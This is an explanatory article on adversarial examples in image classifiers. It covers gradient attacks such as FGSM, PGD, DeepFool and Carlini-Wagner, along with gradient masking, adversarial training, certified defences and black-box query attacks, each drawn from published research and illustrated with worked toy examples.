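# Adversarial examples and the limits of training data: what fooling a classifier shows about how it works

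## What a classifier learns from its training data, and what an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained classifier mislabels it, although its correct label has not changed. Photographs are the best-studied case. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) changed the colour values of a photograph of a school bus by amounts too small for people to notice. A network that had correctly labelled the original then labelled the altered copy an ostrich. Spam filters and malware detectors fail in similar ways, as Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns*, their history of the field. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that, after more than a decade of work, neural networks are still far worse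 than human vision at resisting adversarial examples.

Researchers disagree about what causes adversarial examples. A classifier learns its behaviour from labelled data, so the data is an obvious possible cause, but so are the training method and the large number of values in a picture.

### From pixel values to a label

A digital picture is a list of numbers. Much of the research uses a collection called CIFAR-10, whose pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers per picture. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) lists 60,000 pictures, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The other standard collection, ImageNet, holds larger photographs. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) describes it as more than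 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, labeled largely by crowd workers. ImageNet became the usual test of object recognition through an annual contest that began in 2010, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Some early experiments used MNIST, a simpler collection of handwritten digits.

A classifier is a function that takes such a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. Its formula contains adjustable numbers called weights. In a neural network the computation runs through layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer gives one score $z_c$ per class, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

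$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a CIFAR-10 network gives a picture $x$ a score of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for the other eight classes. The formula turns these scores into probabilities of 0.78 for cat and 0.11 for dog, so the predicted label is cat.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. The usual choice is $-\ln p(c^* \mid x)$, where $c^*$ is the correct class. If the picture does show a cat, the loss is 0.25; if it shows a dog, the loss is 2.25. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Training starts from random weights, takes a small batch of labelled examples, computes the gradient, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. (The same calculus gives a slope for each pixel value, and an attacker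 can use those slopes to raise the loss.)

Nothing in this procedure requires the classifier to resist small changes to its input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a deep network can represent a function that resists such changes, but that ordinary training never specifies one.

### What test accuracy covers

After training, researchers measure accuracy by counting how many unseen test pictures the classifier labels correctly. With 10,000 test pictures and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is only about 0.2 percentage points. But this estimates accuracy only on the training distribution, the population from which both the training and the test pictures are assumed to come. An attacker searches for inputs on which this particular classifier fails, rather than sampling from that population. Because test accuracy is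 an average over the population, a classifier can be wrong on an enormous number of inputs that almost never occur in it and still have the same score.

Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take 256 levels, so there are $256^{3072}$ possible pictures, a number with about 7,400 digits. Most of them look like static and are of little interest, but there are also many possible pictures close to any training picture. If each value can move by at most eight levels up or down, it has 17 options, which gives roughly $10^{3780}$ pictures. A person would find nearly all of them hard to tell from the original, which is the only one in the training set.

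Natural pictures also vary in far fewer ways than the pixels allow. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, but Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the pictures of one class have about 20 dimensions, meaning that about 20 numbers would be enough to describe how they vary. So almost every way an attacker can change a picture moves it away from anything like the training data.

Away from the training pictures, a classifier's output can depend on how it was built and trained as well as on the data, as a very small model shows. Suppose the classifier computes a single weighted sum of a picture's 3,072 values, gives one label if the sum is positive and another if it is negative, and is trained on 1,000 pictures. Those pictures span at most 1,000 directions of image space. Each training step adds multiples of training pictures to the weights, so along the other 2,072 or more directions the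 weights keep their random starting values. If the weights start at zero instead, the trained classifier ignores those directions. The two versions can agree on every training picture and disagree on other pictures, and the data give no reason to prefer either version. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures would be enough to determine the weights of a model this small. A deep network, however, has millions of weights and can fit the same examples with a much wider range of functions, so its architecture and training method determine which one it learns.

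Ordinary inputs can also fall outside what the training data covers. Krizhevsky notes that the automobile class includes sedans and SUVs, that the truck class includes only big trucks, and that neither includes pickups. A network trained on these classes will still assign a pickup some label, but its test accuracy doesn't help predict which one. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the training distribution and the inputs a classifier receives in use, which can occur without an attacker.

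### The definition, and the measures that go with it

Let $x$ be an input with correct label $c^*$, and let $\delta$ be a list of changes, one per pixel value. In the form that Salvatore and colleagues give, $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon .$$

The left-hand condition requires a wrong predicted label. The right-hand one limits the size of the change to $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget, and $p$ names the way of measuring size. Two measures dominate:

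- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. An attacker under an L∞ budget may alter every value in the picture, each by a little.
- The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. An attacker under an L2 budget may spend it on a few values or spread it over all of them.

The most common perturbation budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L∞, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This equals the eight levels in the count above. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.7. Two random points in this space are typically more than 22 apart, so the attacker can search only a tiny region around the original image.

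The formula leaves out one part of the definition, that the true label stays the same. Researchers try to ensure this by choosing a small enough $\epsilon$, which is a judgement about human perception and differs between datasets. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed a change of 0.25 per pixel on MNIST, far more than is used for colour photographs, reasoning that a digit's pixels are essentially ink or no ink and that people can easily read the altered digits. An attacker may make any change within the budget $\epsilon$, and Biggio and Roli call it a common misconception that the attacker must find the smallest one that works. Looking for the smallest change is the right way to measure how sensitive a network is, but a security test should let the attacker use the whole budget and aim for the most confident error.

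Attacks differ in what the attacker wants and what he knows. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as "ostrich". In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, he has neither. Biggio and Roli observe that a black-box attacker still knows something about the classifier. For example, anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that its training pictures showed animals. These attacks all leave the training data unchanged. Tampering with the training data is a separate kind of attack, called poisoning.

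Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try $10^{3780}$ changes per picture, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after all of them. A better attack might cause errors on some of those pictures, so the published figure is an upper estimate. Papers on attacks often report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of correctly labelled inputs that an attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy can be zero even when clean accuracy is high. In the experiments of Salvatore and colleagues, one standard network trained without any defence had a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0%.

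### From spam filters to photographs

The study of adversarial examples began with email spammers, who had found by trial and error that they could get past a filter by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled this mathematically. Its filter gave each feature of a message a number, positive if the feature was more common in spam and negative if it was more common in legitimate mail, and added the numbers up. The spammer had to find the easiest set of changes that brought the total below the filter's threshold. The paper also pointed out that nearly all methods of the time assumed that the process generating the data was independent of the classifier, which is false when spammers adapt to the filter.

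That filter was linear, a plain sum, and for some years researchers hoped that more complicated classifiers would be safer. Biggio and Roli cite a 2013 test in which the strongest attack the testers could think of beat a nonlinear malware detector on only 0.025% of malicious files. But that attack was suited to linear classifiers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online four years later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used the gradient of the nonlinear classifier itself and evaded both neural networks and support vector machines (an older family of classifiers) with high probability. They added keywords to malicious PDF files until a detector classified them as harmless. Five to ten additions were almost always enough against a linear detector. They also altered a handwritten 3 so that a classifier labelled it a 7, although in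 the plain version of the attack the result hardly looked like a 7.

Szegedy's team found the effect by accident while trying to learn what a deep network responds to. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible. The search worked on every network they tried, from small ones for MNIST digits to AlexNet, the large ImageNet network of 2012. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks trained on a separate half of the data. When the team added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, a network still labelled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes less than a tenth as large brought its accuracy to zero. The team concluded that the errors lie in "pockets" of very low probability, which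 random sampling almost never hits even though there is one close to practically every test picture.

### Three explanations

One explanation for adversarial examples is that the training data is too limited or too narrow. Biggio and colleagues already argued that lowering the loss barely constrains the classifier where there are no training examples, and that a finite training set leaves much of the space empty. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, a facade that holds up on naturally occurring data but is exposed as fake at points of low probability. This explains well why training permits the errors, but less well where they occur. Digits under heavy noise are also missing from the training set, yet the network classified half of those correctly. A lack of examples alone doesn't obviously explain why there are wrong answers so close to every picture, in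 directions that noise misses.

Another explanation is that the data contain patterns that predict the label but that people do not use. Training can use any pattern that lowers the loss. If a faint texture is associated with cats in both the training and test pictures, relying on it improves test accuracy, just as relying on ears does. If a change within the budget can also reverse the texture, an attacker can use it to fool the classifier. Researchers call such patterns non-robust features. On this view, the classifier has learned something true about the data, and we are wrong to expect it to have learned the same things as a person. This view easily explains why some pictures fool several networks at once, since networks trained on the same population would pick up the same patterns.

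The remaining explanation is geometric, and holds that functions of very many inputs are fragile whatever the data. Goodfellow and colleagues derive it for a linear score $w \cdot x$ with $n$ weights of average size $m$. An attacker who moves each value by $\epsilon$, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, changes the score by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n .$$

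For a CIFAR-10 picture and a budget of 8/255, this is about $96m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are similar in size, these random changes shift the score by only about $1.7m$, which fits what Szegedy's team saw with noise. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same calculation to apply to them. Salvatore and colleagues offer another geometric account, in which the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class fill so much of image space that every picture lies near one of them.

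The linear argument is incomplete. Whether a shift of $96m$ changes the label depends on the gap between the two classes' scores, which can also grow with the number of pixels if the classes differ a little in all of them. That gap comes from the data, so geometry alone cannot explain adversarial examples, even for a linear classifier.

More than one of these explanations may be true, but they lead to different predictions. If the cause is too few examples, more pictures from the same source should make a classifier more robust. If the cause is predictive patterns in the data, more of the same pictures would only reinforce them, and the remedy would be to edit the patterns out. If geometry alone is responsible, neither step should help much, and classifiers trained on quite different collections should fail at about the same rate.

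## Attacks that use the classifier's gradient, and what they measure

A gradient attack requires access to the classifier's weights. It keeps them fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of pictures. Some gradient attacks raise the loss as much as they can within a set limit on how much the picture changes, and others look for the smallest change that causes an error.

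A classifier with only two inputs is enough to show how they work. Let its score be

$$s(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5 ,$$

with label A for a positive score and label B for a negative one. The input (0.6, 0.5) has a score of 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2, so it gets label A, which we can suppose is correct. The slopes of the score are 2 and −1 everywhere. To cause an error, the attacker has to lower the first input and raise the second.

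### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x, c^*)\big).$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the list of slopes of the loss, one per pixel value. The sign function turns each slope into +1 or −1, so every value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. With a budget of 0.1, the example input moves to (0.5, 0.6). Its new score is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the label changes to B.

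The score fell by 0.3, which is the budget times the sum of the weights' sizes, 0.1 × (2 + 1). Taking the sign of the gradient suits an L∞ budget because that budget limits each value's change separately, so the attacker can move every value by the full 0.1, however small its slope. Under an L2 budget, the best direction would be the gradient itself, which changes inputs with steep slopes more than the others.

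The method treats the loss as linear across the whole budget. When the loss is linear, as the score above is, no other change within the budget does more damage. For a deep network, linearity is an approximation, but the method needs only one gradient calculation per picture. Szegedy's team had solved a separate optimisation problem for every picture, and Goodfellow and colleagues wanted something fast enough to use during training.

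The attack worked well on the networks of the time. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a network's label for a photograph with a step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record.

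### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The slopes of a deep network change as the picture moves, so a direction that raises the loss at the start may stop raising it halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recalculates the slopes after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, c^*)\big)\Big).$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than the budget, and $\Pi$ is a projection that returns the picture to the allowed region. Under an L∞ budget, the projection is clipping, which moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from its original back to a distance of exactly $\epsilon$. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and the attacker can repeat it from several such points and keep the result that is worst for the classifier.

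Suppose the attacker of the two-input classifier has a budget of 0.05 and takes steps of 0.04. The first step leads to (0.56, 0.54), with a score of 0.08. The second would lead to (0.52, 0.58), but both inputs would then have moved by 0.08, so the projection returns them to (0.55, 0.55). The score there is 0.05, and further steps change nothing. The attack has failed, and because the score is linear, every other attack with this budget would fail too. With a deep network, a failed PGD attack doesn't rule out a successful one, because PGD could have stopped at a local maximum of the loss when another point within the budget had a higher loss.

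In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) investigated how often this happens by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test pictures. The runs ended at many different points, and the directions from the picture to these points were close to perpendicular to one another. But the losses there were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that their runs could have missed isolated points with a much higher loss.

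The extra steps matter. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, then attacked it with the usual budget of 8/255. The network labelled 56.1% of the test pictures correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. Testing it with FGSM alone would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten points.

### The smallest change that works

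FGSM and PGD take the budget as given. To learn how sensitive a classifier is at a particular picture, researchers instead look for the distance to the nearest point with a different label. For a linear score there is an exact answer, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, take as their starting point. The smallest L2 change runs straight to the boundary where the score is zero:

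$$r = -\frac{s(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w .$$

In the example this is (−0.08, +0.04), with a length of about 0.089. If the attacker measures size by the L∞ norm, the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary moves each input by the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 0.2/3, or about 0.067. The sign step of 0.1 succeeded because it was larger than this, and the PGD attack could not succeed because its budget of 0.05 was smaller.

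DeepFool applies the L2 formula to a network by approximation. It replaces each class score with its tangent at the current picture, a linear function with the same value and slopes there. It then works out which rival class has the nearest boundary, moves the picture to that boundary, and repeats the calculation from the new picture until the label changes. A final overshoot of 2% pushes the picture across the boundary. The procedure is greedy, so it may not find the smallest change, but the size of the change it finds is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest boundary.

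On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the picture's L2 length. The search by Szegedy's team averaged 2.4%, but took more than 50 seconds per picture, compared with about one second for DeepFool. FGSM needed 12%, partly because it is designed for the L∞ norm and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the same size of change for every picture, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. On GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet network, DeepFool's changes averaged only 0.19% of the picture's L2 length.

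Carlini and Wagner published another widely used search in 2016. They aimed it at a defence that had held up against both FGSM and the search by Szegedy's team. As *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets it out, the attack picks a target class $t$ and minimises

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(0,\; \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x')\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$. The first term is the size of the change. The second is the margin by which the target class trails the leading class, and it falls to zero as soon as the target leads. From then on the attack only has to shrink the change. The cross-entropy loss used in training never reaches zero, so it would keep pushing for more confidence in the target class at the cost of a larger change.

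The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms, and the attacker must search for a good value. In the two-input example with target B, setting $c$ to 0.04 gives a change of (−0.04, +0.02). The score is then 0.1, still short of the boundary, because a larger change would increase the distance term by more than it reduced the margin term. Setting $c$ to 0.08 gives (−0.08, +0.04), the same change as the exact formula. Researchers also use the margin term in PGD in place of the usual loss.

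### What many dimensions do to the attack

With two inputs, the attacker had to move each by 0.067, or about 17 of 256 brightness levels. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs. Suppose a linear classifier gives each input a weight of size 0.01. By the earlier calculation for linear scores, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 who chooses the direction of each change from the sign of its weight shifts the score by about 0.96, while random changes of the same size typically shift it by only about 0.017. If a picture has a score of 0.2, the attacker can lower it to zero by moving each value less than two levels in the chosen direction. Fewer than one in $10^{28}$ random changes would lower the score that far, even with the full eight levels.

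This suggests another explanation for why noise failed to fool the classifier, which Szegedy's team took as evidence that errors lie in "pockets". In the linear example, the region of errors fills half of the space, yet noise almost never reaches it. Goodfellow and colleagues found broad regions of error in a network too. As they moved a digit further along the attack direction, the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes.

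Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared gradient-aligned and random changes on networks that each separated two CIFAR-10 classes. Their gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of the test pictures. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those pictures, with L2 lengths up to twice that of the successful attack, and only 0.17% of the pictures were mislabelled even once. The share rose to 2.6% with random changes up to five times as long as the attack, and to 41% with changes up to ten times as long. On ImageNet, where a picture has about 150,000 values, random changes up to ten times as long fooled a standard network on only 2.5% of the pictures vulnerable to the gradient attack. They also proved that for a point near a flat boundary, the chance that random noise crosses the boundary falls exponentially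 as the number of dimensions grows.

### The linear explanation and its limits

Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples. Engineers design deep networks to be nearly linear because linear functions are easier to train. The most common nonlinear unit, for instance, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit along the attack direction, the network's class scores changed in nearly straight lines. They took FGSM's success as further evidence, since the attack assumes linearity.

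Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a network whose units respond only to inputs near a learned centre, and more weakly with distance. It mislabelled 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. However, these units handle ordinary variation in the pictures poorly. When the researchers tried to build deep versions that resisted attack, the networks fitted even their training data poorly.

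Other results are evidence against linearity as a complete explanation. PGD improves on FGSM, which would be impossible if the network were linear across the whole budget, because FGSM would then already be the best possible L∞ attack. Mądry and colleagues also found successful changes that pointed against the gradient at the original picture, which cannot happen with a linear function.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, questioned the arithmetic, arguing that the score can grow with the number of inputs as fast as the shift an attacker can cause. They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier on each size. To fool the classifier on 99% of the test digits, they needed about the same change per pixel at both sizes, and the altered digits looked equally distorted.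 The test shows that a high pixel count isn't enough to make a classifier easy to fool, but it doesn't cover larger pictures that hold more independent information, because enlarging a digit by interpolation adds pixels without adding detail.

Tanay and Griffin also object to the linear explanation by giving a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each picture has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 pictures of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the pixels in the right half evenly. To change its label, an attacker has to turn the right half from black towards white, and by then a person would change the label too. The problem is artificial, as they admit, but the linear explanation doesn't predict this result.

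They proposed that the trouble comes from the angle of the boundary. Suppose that in the training data for a two-input classifier, class A has a first input above 0.7, class B has one below 0.3, and the second input always lies between 0.499 and 0.501. The score $x_1 - 0.5$ separates the classes perfectly, and so does

$$(x_1 - 0.5) + 100\,(x_2 - 0.5),$$

because the added term never exceeds 0.1 on such data. At the input (0.8, 0.5), an attacker of the simple score has to lower the first input by more than 0.3. With the added term, lowering the second input by slightly more than 0.003 is enough. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. A classifier can lean heavily on a direction in which the data hardly vary, with almost no effect on its test accuracy, and then a tiny movement in that direction changes the label.

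Training data constrain a classifier only weakly in directions where the data barely vary. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers for 3s and 7s, the tilt appeared when the classifier overfitted, meaning that it fitted accidents of the training set. With a strong penalty on large weights, the attacker had to make visible changes that resembled the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. With a weak penalty, the error rate on test digits rose, and changes that looked like faint noise were enough to fool the classifier.

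Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks fail for the same reason, but they didn't test this. Overfitting also doesn't readily explain why networks trained on different data give the same altered picture the same wrong label, as Goodfellow and colleagues had already pointed out. If each network had fitted chance patterns in its own training set, the networks should make different errors.

### Why a failed attack proves little

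A successful attack shows that the classifier can be fooled on one picture, since anyone can check that the label is wrong, but a failed attack may only mean that the attack was bad. Suppose someone defends the two-input classifier by rounding each input to the nearest tenth before computing the score. Changing either input slightly no longer changes the score, so every slope is zero. FGSM and PGD started from the input itself stay where they are, and the classifier appears perfectly robust. Yet moving both inputs by just over 0.05 makes them round to (0.5, 0.6), which the classifier labels incorrectly. The undefended classifier could withstand any change up to 0.067, so rounding has made it less robust at this input while making it appear more robust.

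Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference, all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking. The team broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the defenders had chosen. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven. The other two defences, both versions of adversarial training, kept accuracies of 47% and 15%.

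Each type of masking needed its own remedy:

- Some defences, like the rounding above, have slopes that are zero, undefined or wrong. The attacker runs the real defence to compute the score, but replaces the troublesome part with a smooth approximation when computing the slopes. For rounding, the approximation can simply be to leave the input alone. The slopes of 2 and −1 then return, and the attack works again.
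- Others alter the input at random before classifying it, so that a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- A third group passes the input through a long chain of repeated calculations, in which the slopes shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of different variables and so avoids computing slopes through the chain.

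Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an evaluation has gone wrong: a single-step attack does better than a many-step one, an attacker without the weights does better than one with them, or random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses. A larger budget should produce more errors, and an unlimited one should reduce accuracy to zero, since the attacker can then replace the whole picture. Mądry and colleagues applied the same reasoning to an earlier claim of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, so the true accuracy could not have been that high.

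These checks still depend on the diligence of whoever runs the attack, who may well be the inventor of the defence. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, reduces that dependence by running a fixed set of four attacks, including modified versions of PGD, with no settings for the user to tune. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, report that for adversarially trained networks like theirs, a 40-step PGD attack on the margin loss gives accuracies only about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack, with much less computation. AutoAttack is more useful for unfamiliar defences, where one method may fail for reasons nobody has noticed. But because its attacks are fixed, a new defence may still need an attack designed for it.

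Some researchers have hoped to learn more by recording the whole path of an attack rather than just its result. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, did this for a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. One copy had ordinary training, and two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Their robust accuracies under 20-step PGD differed widely:

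| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.1 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Along the attack paths, the average loss of the two adversarially trained networks rose similarly, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that a smooth or slow rise in the loss doesn't measure robustness, because the two networks differ by 60 points at the larger budget. The comparison supports this less than it seems to, because the paths come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks are almost equally robust and we would expect similar losses.

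The steadiness of the gradient's direction was more informative. The similarity between successive gradients, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, averaged 0.76 at the first step for the network trained at 0.1, but only 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, which was more robust. Durgule found that the number of steps before the first error separated the three networks best, but that is nearly the same measurement as robust accuracy. The study covers one small architecture and did not use AutoAttack. Its table does show that robust accuracy means little when reported without the budget, since doubling the budget reduced one network's accuracy from 73% to 8%.

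A certified guarantee is a proof that no errors exist within a stated distance of an input. For the two-input classifier, 0.067 is already such a guarantee, but deep networks have no formula as simple. Randomised smoothing, the subject of a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, instead changes the classifier so that it adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has the network label each copy, and returns the most common label. When two pictures are close together compared with the noise, their noisy copies overlap so much that the votes for each label can differ only slightly. A large majority for one picture therefore guarantees the same result for every picture within a distance that depends on the majority and the noise. This holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no amount of testing can establish. But it applies only to the voting classifier and only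 within that distance, and each answer requires many runs of the network. Sutton and colleagues object that in high dimensions one would need an enormous number of noisy copies to expect a single error, even for a very vulnerable picture. This is a good reason not to use noise to search for errors in the original network, but it doesn't refute the guarantee, which depends on the size of the majority and doesn't require finding an error.

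### Putting the attack inside the training loop

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the pictures as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss after an attacker has done his worst. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c^*)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, c^*)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training distribution. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training.

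The procedure runs PGD on each picture in a training batch against the current weights, computes the loss on the altered pictures with their correct labels, and moves the weights to lower it. It attacks a picture afresh each time the picture comes up, because the weights have changed. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two brightness levels each, within the usual budget of eight. In the two-input example with a budget of 0.1, training would compute the loss as if the input had a score of −0.1 instead of 0.2. For any linear classifier, the worst-case score of an input whose correct label is the positive class is its ordinary score minus $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training can lower the worst-case loss by shrinking weights that contribute little to the score.

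A classical theorem justifies using the gradient at the attacked picture if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

The strength of the attack used in training also matters. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mixture of clean digits and digits altered by FGSM, which cut its error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues later trained networks with FGSM at large budgets, the networks learned to handle the particular changes FGSM makes and had no resistance to PGD.

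Adversarial training can also be seen as a way of adding data. It supplies labelled pictures from regions that the original collection leaves empty, on the assumption that each altered picture keeps its original label. Goodfellow and colleagues trained control networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the FGSM changes, and these networks still mislabelled 86% to 90% of the digits altered by FGSM. The added pictures therefore have to lie in the directions where the current classifier fails, rather than at random around each training picture. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability (2019)* conjectures that this is because adversarial training removes boundary tilting along directions in which the data vary little.

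The main practical drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation, because every step of the attack needs its own gradient calculation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation with the commonly used ten-step attack. The network also has to be larger. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that could learn MNIST with normal training assigned every digit to the same class under adversarial training. They explain that a network with enough capacity can draw the more complicated boundary needed to keep a whole region around each picture on the correct side.

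Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, even in large networks. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Its robust accuracy after adversarial training was 45.8%, which later networks have greatly exceeded. Theorists have proved that a conflict between clean and robust accuracy is unavoidable for some kinds of data, but clean accuracy does not always fall. In the MNIST experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training slightly lowered the error rate on clean digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

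## Attacks from outside: queries, transfer and physical objects

The gradient attacks need the classifier's weights, which the owner of an online service or the maker of a car normally keeps secret. An outsider can still submit pictures and look at the answers. Some services return a score for every class, some return scores for the top few, and many return only a label. Researchers have built attacks for all three cases. They have also found that a picture an attacker designs to fool his own classifier can often fool someone else's.

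### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who receives scores can use them to measure the slopes of the score. Suppose he doesn't know that the two-input classifier's score is $2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$, and his input is (0.6, 0.5). He asks for the scores at (0.61, 0.5) and (0.59, 0.5) and gets 0.22 and 0.18. The difference of 0.04 over a distance of 0.02 gives a slope of 2. Two more queries give the other slope, −1, and he can then run FGSM or PGD as if he had the weights.

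Two queries per input come to more than 6,000 for one gradient of a CIFAR-10 picture and about 300,000 for an ImageNet photograph, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the cost by measuring along random directions. Their attack adds a faint noise pattern $u_i$ to the picture, then subtracts the same pattern, and compares the two probabilities of the class the attacker wants. With $n$ patterns of size $\sigma$, the estimate is

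$$g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,p(x+\sigma u_i) - p(x-\sigma u_i)\,\big]\,u_i .$$

Each pattern counts positively if it raises the probability and negatively if it lowers it. The estimate is rough because it captures only the part of the gradient along the directions tried. But where the probability is close to linear, the estimate never points in a direction that lowers it, and PGD can make progress with any direction that raises it. The attack needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier ones that estimated the gradient pixel by pixel.

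If the service reveals only the top label and its score, the attacker can't see how changing the image affects the probability of another class. In that case, Ilyas and colleagues start from a picture of the target class, which already has the label they want. They alternate between blending in the original picture and raising the target's probability, until the image is the original with a small change. They used this method for a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned up to ten labels with scores whose meaning Google did not publish.

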